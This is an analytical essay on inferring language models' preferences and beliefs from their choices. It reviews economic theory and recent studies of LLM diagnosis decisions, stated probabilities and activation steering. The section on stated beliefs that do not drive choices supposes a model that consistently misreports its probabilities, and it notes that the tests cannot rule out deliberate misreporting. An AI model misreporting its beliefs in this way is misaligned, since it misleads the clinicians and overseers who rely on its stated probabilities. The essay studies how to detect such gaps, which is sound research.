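People can still judge what others want and when they have made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they did not learn these from behaviour alone. The assumptions are not uniform, since people disagree about which of Allais's choices are rational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument.

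To infer a language model's preferences from its choices, we have to assume that it doesn't consistently choose the opposite of what it prefers. This assumption is easy to support. An experimenter can tell the model to collect as much coffee as possible, then as little as possible. If it succeeds both times, anyone who rejects the assumption has to believe that the model reliably achieves other people's goals and reliably defeats its own. The model's choices cannot refute that, but we would need some reason to believe it. Separate tests for errors also rest on an assumption, since asking a model to restate a probability is informative only if the model is trying to answer correctly.

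### Coffee mugs and electricity bills

Economists face the same problem when they try to work out what would make people better off. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Their median valuation of the mug was $3.12. Other students were given the mug first and then asked at what prices they would sell it, and their median was $7.12. Owning the mug for a few minutes seems a poor reason to value it twice as much, but we cannot tell from that which figure is wrong.

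*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a method that does not require an answer to this question. It separates the options from *ancillary conditions*, such as the options' order or labelling, which may affect a choice but should not count in judging what is good for the person. Roughly, a person unambiguously chooses x over y if they never choose y when x is available, whatever the conditions. GPT-4o chose 10,000 dollars over a car in both orders, so the money would count as unambiguously chosen. At 3,000 dollars, its choice depended on the order, so neither option would count as unambiguously chosen.

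The method needs no theory of what the chooser really wants, but it can leave many comparisons undecided. "Never" is a demanding standard for a language model that samples its answers, because one stray reply in a thousand can leave a comparison undecided. Each new wording an experimenter tries can do the same. To settle more comparisons, Bernheim and Rangel allow economists to *prune* the evidence by setting aside some choices, such as those made in situations that confuse or manipulate the chooser.

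Bernheim and Rangel themselves point out that we cannot determine from choices alone which choices to discard. Their example is someone who chooses x over y on the spot but y over x in advance. One economist might discard the choice made on the spot as a lapse of self-control, while another might discard the choice made in advance, arguing that people properly appreciate a reward only when it is in front of them.

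Infante and colleagues object to a bolder practice, which they call *preference purification*. It treats inconsistent choices as mistakes and tries to work out what the person would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. In their view, this assumes a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and nobody has explained how that agent reasons. In one of their examples, workers choosing snacks for delivery a week later were more likely to pick unhealthy ones if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were presumably hungrier. We can call the effect of the time of day irrational and still not know whether a worker free of it would want an apple or a Mars bar.

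They aim this criticism at the economist Richard Thaler, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and Hausman. It can apply to Bernheim and Rangel's method only when someone prunes choices, and then whether it applies depends on the reason for pruning. Discarding a choice because the person misread a label doesn't require assuming an inner agent, but discarding it because it fails to express the person's true values comes close to assuming one. *The econ within or the econ above* defends purification by appealing to structural rationality, roughly the coherence of a person's attitudes, rather than to a reasoning process inside the person. But we could not tell from coherence alone whether to revise the 3.12 dollars or the 7.12.

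Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clearly mistakes. When suppliers sell the same energy at different prices, a customer who picks a more expensive tariff is making a mistake, because we can safely assume that people prefer to pay less for the same thing. A model that reads a printed probability of 0.5 as 0.4 has also made a mistake, whatever its preferences, because the prompt states the correct value. But no comparable fact determines how risk-averse the model should be.

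### Two models that make the same diagnoses

Even when there is a fact to be wrong about, choices may not show whether a model has got it wrong. Suppose a model has to decide whether a patient is ill. It gives illness a probability p, and it treats a missed case as costing M and a false alarm as costing F. To keep the expected cost down, it should diagnose illness when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, or equivalently when

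[p / (1 − p)] × (M / F) > 1.

The decision depends only on the odds of illness multiplied by the weight the model gives a missed case relative to a false alarm.

Suppose the evidence warrants a probability of 0.2 that a patient has the condition, which is odds of 1 to 4. A model that assigns this probability and weighs a missed case four times as heavily as a false alarm is on the borderline between flagging the patient and not, because the odds multiplied by that weight equal 1. A model that weighs the two errors equally but assigns a probability of 0.5 is also on the borderline. If the second model overstates the odds fourfold for every patient, the two models will always make the same choices, even though the second needs better information and the first may only have different priorities from the hospital's.

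Letting the models refer patients for further tests does not separate these explanations. A model with correct beliefs that assigns a loss of 4 to a missed case, 1 to a false alarm and 0.4 to a referral will refer patients whose probability of illness is between 0.1 and 0.6. A model that assigns a loss of 1 to either error and 0.21 to a referral, but overstates the odds of illness by a factor of 2.45, will refer patients in the same range.

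### Asking for the belief separately

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, try to solve this problem by measuring the belief directly. In one conversation, they described a patient to a language model and asked for the probability that the patient had a particular condition. In a separate conversation, they asked whether the model could make a diagnosis and what it would say if it had to. They counted "no" to the first question as deferring. Assuming that the stated probabilities were the language model's real beliefs, they then used a random utility model to find the penalties for a missed case, a false alarm and a deferral that best explained the decisions.

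The patients came from two public datasets, on heart disease and diabetes, and from two clinician-specified statistical models of fever and crying in children. The four systems were DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 at its minimal and high reasoning settings, all now superseded.

The table shows how often each model's decision was the best one given the relevant probability and costs. The first column uses the costs the model stated when asked. For the other columns, Yamin and colleagues fitted the costs to the model's decisions under the prompt in question.

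| Model | Stated costs | Plain prompt | Own probability supplied | Correct probability supplied | Told what costs to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% | 89.8% | 77.4% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% | 99.2% | 77.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% | 90.6% | 76.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% | 98.8% | 73.7% |

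The fitted costs explain the decisions better than the stated costs do, but the comparison favours the fitted costs because the researchers chose them to match the decisions. A high score can also be easy to get. Some models almost always deferred in some settings, and a model that deferred on every patient would score 100 per cent with a deferral cost of zero, even though its decisions would not show how it weighs a missed case against a false alarm.

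All four models stated a higher cost for missed cases, relative to false alarms, than their decisions implied. Yamin and colleagues conclude that models describe their own goals badly. But they asked the models what the costs "should be" in a system for supporting clinical decisions. A doctor could answer that question sincerely and still apply a different standard in practice. The result is better evidence of a gap between a recommended policy and an actual one than of a failure of self-knowledge.

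Telling the models which costs to use usually moved the fitted costs towards the instructed ones, but often too far or not far enough. The cost ratios moved in the wrong direction in 12.5 per cent of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 25 per cent with minimal reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 did worst on this measure.

Supplying the correct probability can rule out a mistaken belief in the diagnosis example. If a model accepts that the probability is 0.2 and still diagnoses illness, it can't be doing so because it believes 0.5. However, the models also became more willing to decide when they had a probability, and the fitted penalty for deferring rose. Yamin and colleagues predicted how much the correct probabilities would reduce the harm from bad decisions if the penalties stayed the same. These predictions had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual reductions. When they refitted the penalties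 after supplying the probabilities, the correlation was 0.75, but they had fitted those penalties to the same decisions whose results they were predicting.

Yamin and colleagues interpret this as a change in the models' effective preferences, but it may instead result from the prompt's wording. The prompt asked "Can you make a decision?", which a model may interpret as asking whether it has enough information. A probability provides some information, so the model would stop answering "no". The fitted penalty for deferring would then rise even if the model's aversion to deferring stayed the same.

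### If the stated belief does not drive the choice

One column in the table is a particular problem for the method. When GPT-5 with high reasoning was given its own earlier probability, the share of its decisions that were consistent with the costs rose from 74.6 to 100 per cent. If that probability had already been the basis for its decisions, repeating it should have changed little. Either the model had been using some other belief, or seeing a number made it switch to a different decision procedure.

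*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study of the same models and conditions, tested stated beliefs without assuming how bad each kind of error is. The test compares patients to whom a model gives the same probability of illness, such as 30 per cent. If those it diagnoses as ill are ill more often than the rest, its decisions draw on information that the stated probability leaves out. All 16 combinations of model and condition failed, though often by a small margin. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting illness by an average of 15 per cent for Llama and 5 to 6 per cent for the other models.

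A failure need not mean that the model is hiding something. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models reason about the same case several times and then asked for a probability. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case depended on the reasoning that preceded them. A model that reasons afresh before it decides may therefore have a somewhat different belief from the one it stated in another conversation.

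Passing the test would not solve the problem either. Suppose a model divides every patient's odds of illness by four before stating a probability, so that it states 0.2 when it believes 0.5. Anyone who knew this could recover the model's beliefs, so its stated probabilities leave out no information. They also rise and fall with its decisions, as another of Yamin and colleagues' tests requires. But if the model weighs missed cases and false alarms equally, the fitting method will give missed cases four times the weight of false alarms. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cannot rule out deliberate misreporting.

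The later paper tested whether its cost estimates were sensitive to errors in the stated beliefs. Random errors that shifted the probabilities by about 10 per cent changed the typical cost ratio by at most 2.5 per cent. But random errors largely cancel out over many patients, unlike a consistent fourfold distortion. If the stated belief is not the one that drives the choice, the fitted costs still summarise how a model's decisions relate to its statements and may predict new decisions, but they reflect both the model's preferences and its misreporting of beliefs.

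*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports that models' decisions about whether to take on contracts were approximately rational given the chances of success the models stated. The researchers allowed any utility function that rises with profit, so the result supports a link between the stated chances and the decisions but has the same limitation.

Instructing a model to act at a given threshold can expose a consistent distortion in its stated probabilities. Smolin and Wilder told models to act only if the probability of an event was above a given level, such as one in three. A model whose stated odds were a quarter of its underlying estimate would start to act at a stated probability of only 11 per cent, because the underlying estimate would then be one in three. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models for which they illustrate this, acted close to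 the instructed thresholds, whether the instruction took the form of a probability, a pair of costs or a bet. Weaker models strayed further, and their thresholds depended on the form of the instruction.

Smolin and Wilder also fitted a single number per case, which they interpret as a degree of belief, to 16 kinds of answer. The cases concerned kidney disease, a social deduction game and the results of experiments. In the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. This is good evidence that the probabilities these models state are close to those that guide their decisions in such tasks. This conclusion depends on the assumption that the model is trying to follow the instruction, and it may not extend to prompts that leave the model to set its own threshold.

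### Looking inside the model

The remaining option is to look for the belief and the goal inside the network. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this in a poker example. Alice has a hand that Bob can beat only with two particular cards, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet. Perhaps she wants his money and judges from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she has the exact opposite goal, to flatter him by losing, and judges from his confidence that he has the better hand.

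If Alice were a computer program, her code might show whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she calls when her chances are good or bad. But this works only if the variable called "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning. A neural network has no such labels. If we reverse the sign of a unit's output and of every weight applied to it, the network computes the same function, so a high output could represent something to seek or something to avoid.

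Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, went further than reading a network and changed its choices from inside. They first had Gemma 2 9B make 3,000 choices between gambles with prizes of 0, 50 and 100 dollars. After each choice, the chosen gamble stayed and a random new one replaced the other. Their method assumes that the model picks gamble x over gamble y with probability

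v(x) / (v(x) + v(y)),

where v is a fixed positive value for each gamble. Over a long run, each gamble should then appear in proportion to its value. This is the softmax rule again, with the logarithm of v as the utility, so the method starts by assuming one utility function plus noise.

They then recorded the network's activity while it judged how appealing each gamble was, and found the pattern that best predicted the values. Adding this pattern to the network's activity made the model more likely to gamble in four well-known test choices, such as the choice between an 80 per cent chance of $4,000 and a sure $3,000, and subtracting it made the model more cautious. A pattern derived from words such as "danger" and "safety" had little effect on these choices.

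This is stronger evidence than the classifiers Mazeika and colleagues trained, because the intervention changes what the model does. It is still unclear what the pattern represents. Anyone who wants money will favour gambles with a better chance of 100 dollars, so the pattern could reflect an estimate of the average payoff as well as an attitude to risk.

The same patterns also changed how risky the model rated everyday activities such as bungee jumping. When Zhu and colleagues steered it towards risk, it described stealing a cable television connection as a relatively minor offence. A model that gambles more after steering may have come to like risk more, or to judge the gambles less risky. Changing the network therefore raises the same diagnosis problem as changing the prompt.

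The intervention affected ratings most in layer 8, early in the network, and choices most in layer 39, near the output. Zhu and colleagues compare this to how people perceive before they decide, which might suggest a way to separate belief from preference. But they fitted a different pattern in each layer, so the two peaks need not come from the same internal state. An intervention so close to the output could also push the model towards an answer without changing how it values the options. In the sample prompt, the gamble is option A and the sure amount is option B. If every prompt used that order, a push towards "A" would look like a taste for risk.

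The pattern also depended on how Zhu and colleagues measured the preference. When they used the prices the model would pay for the gambles, the resulting pattern correlated with the original at −0.63 in the first layer and 0.64 in the forty-first. Looking inside the model did not show whether to trust its choices or its prices.

Measuring beliefs from a model's internal representations also requires assumptions. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) argues that coherence alone is not enough for a representation to count as a belief, and reports that a method relying mainly on coherence proved fragile.

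Internal evidence can still help if an experiment makes the competing explanations predict different results. In the diagnosis example, an experimenter could look for an internal state that seems to encode how likely the patient is to be ill, change it, and observe both the diagnosis and a bet on the patient's test result. If the state encodes that belief, both should change, but if it encodes the weight on missed cases, only the diagnosis should. This assumes that the model uses the same belief in both tasks and that the harm of a missed case matters only to the diagnosis. These assumptions are much weaker than assuming that the model contains a rational agent, and Smolin and Wilder's results already give some support to the first in the most capable models.
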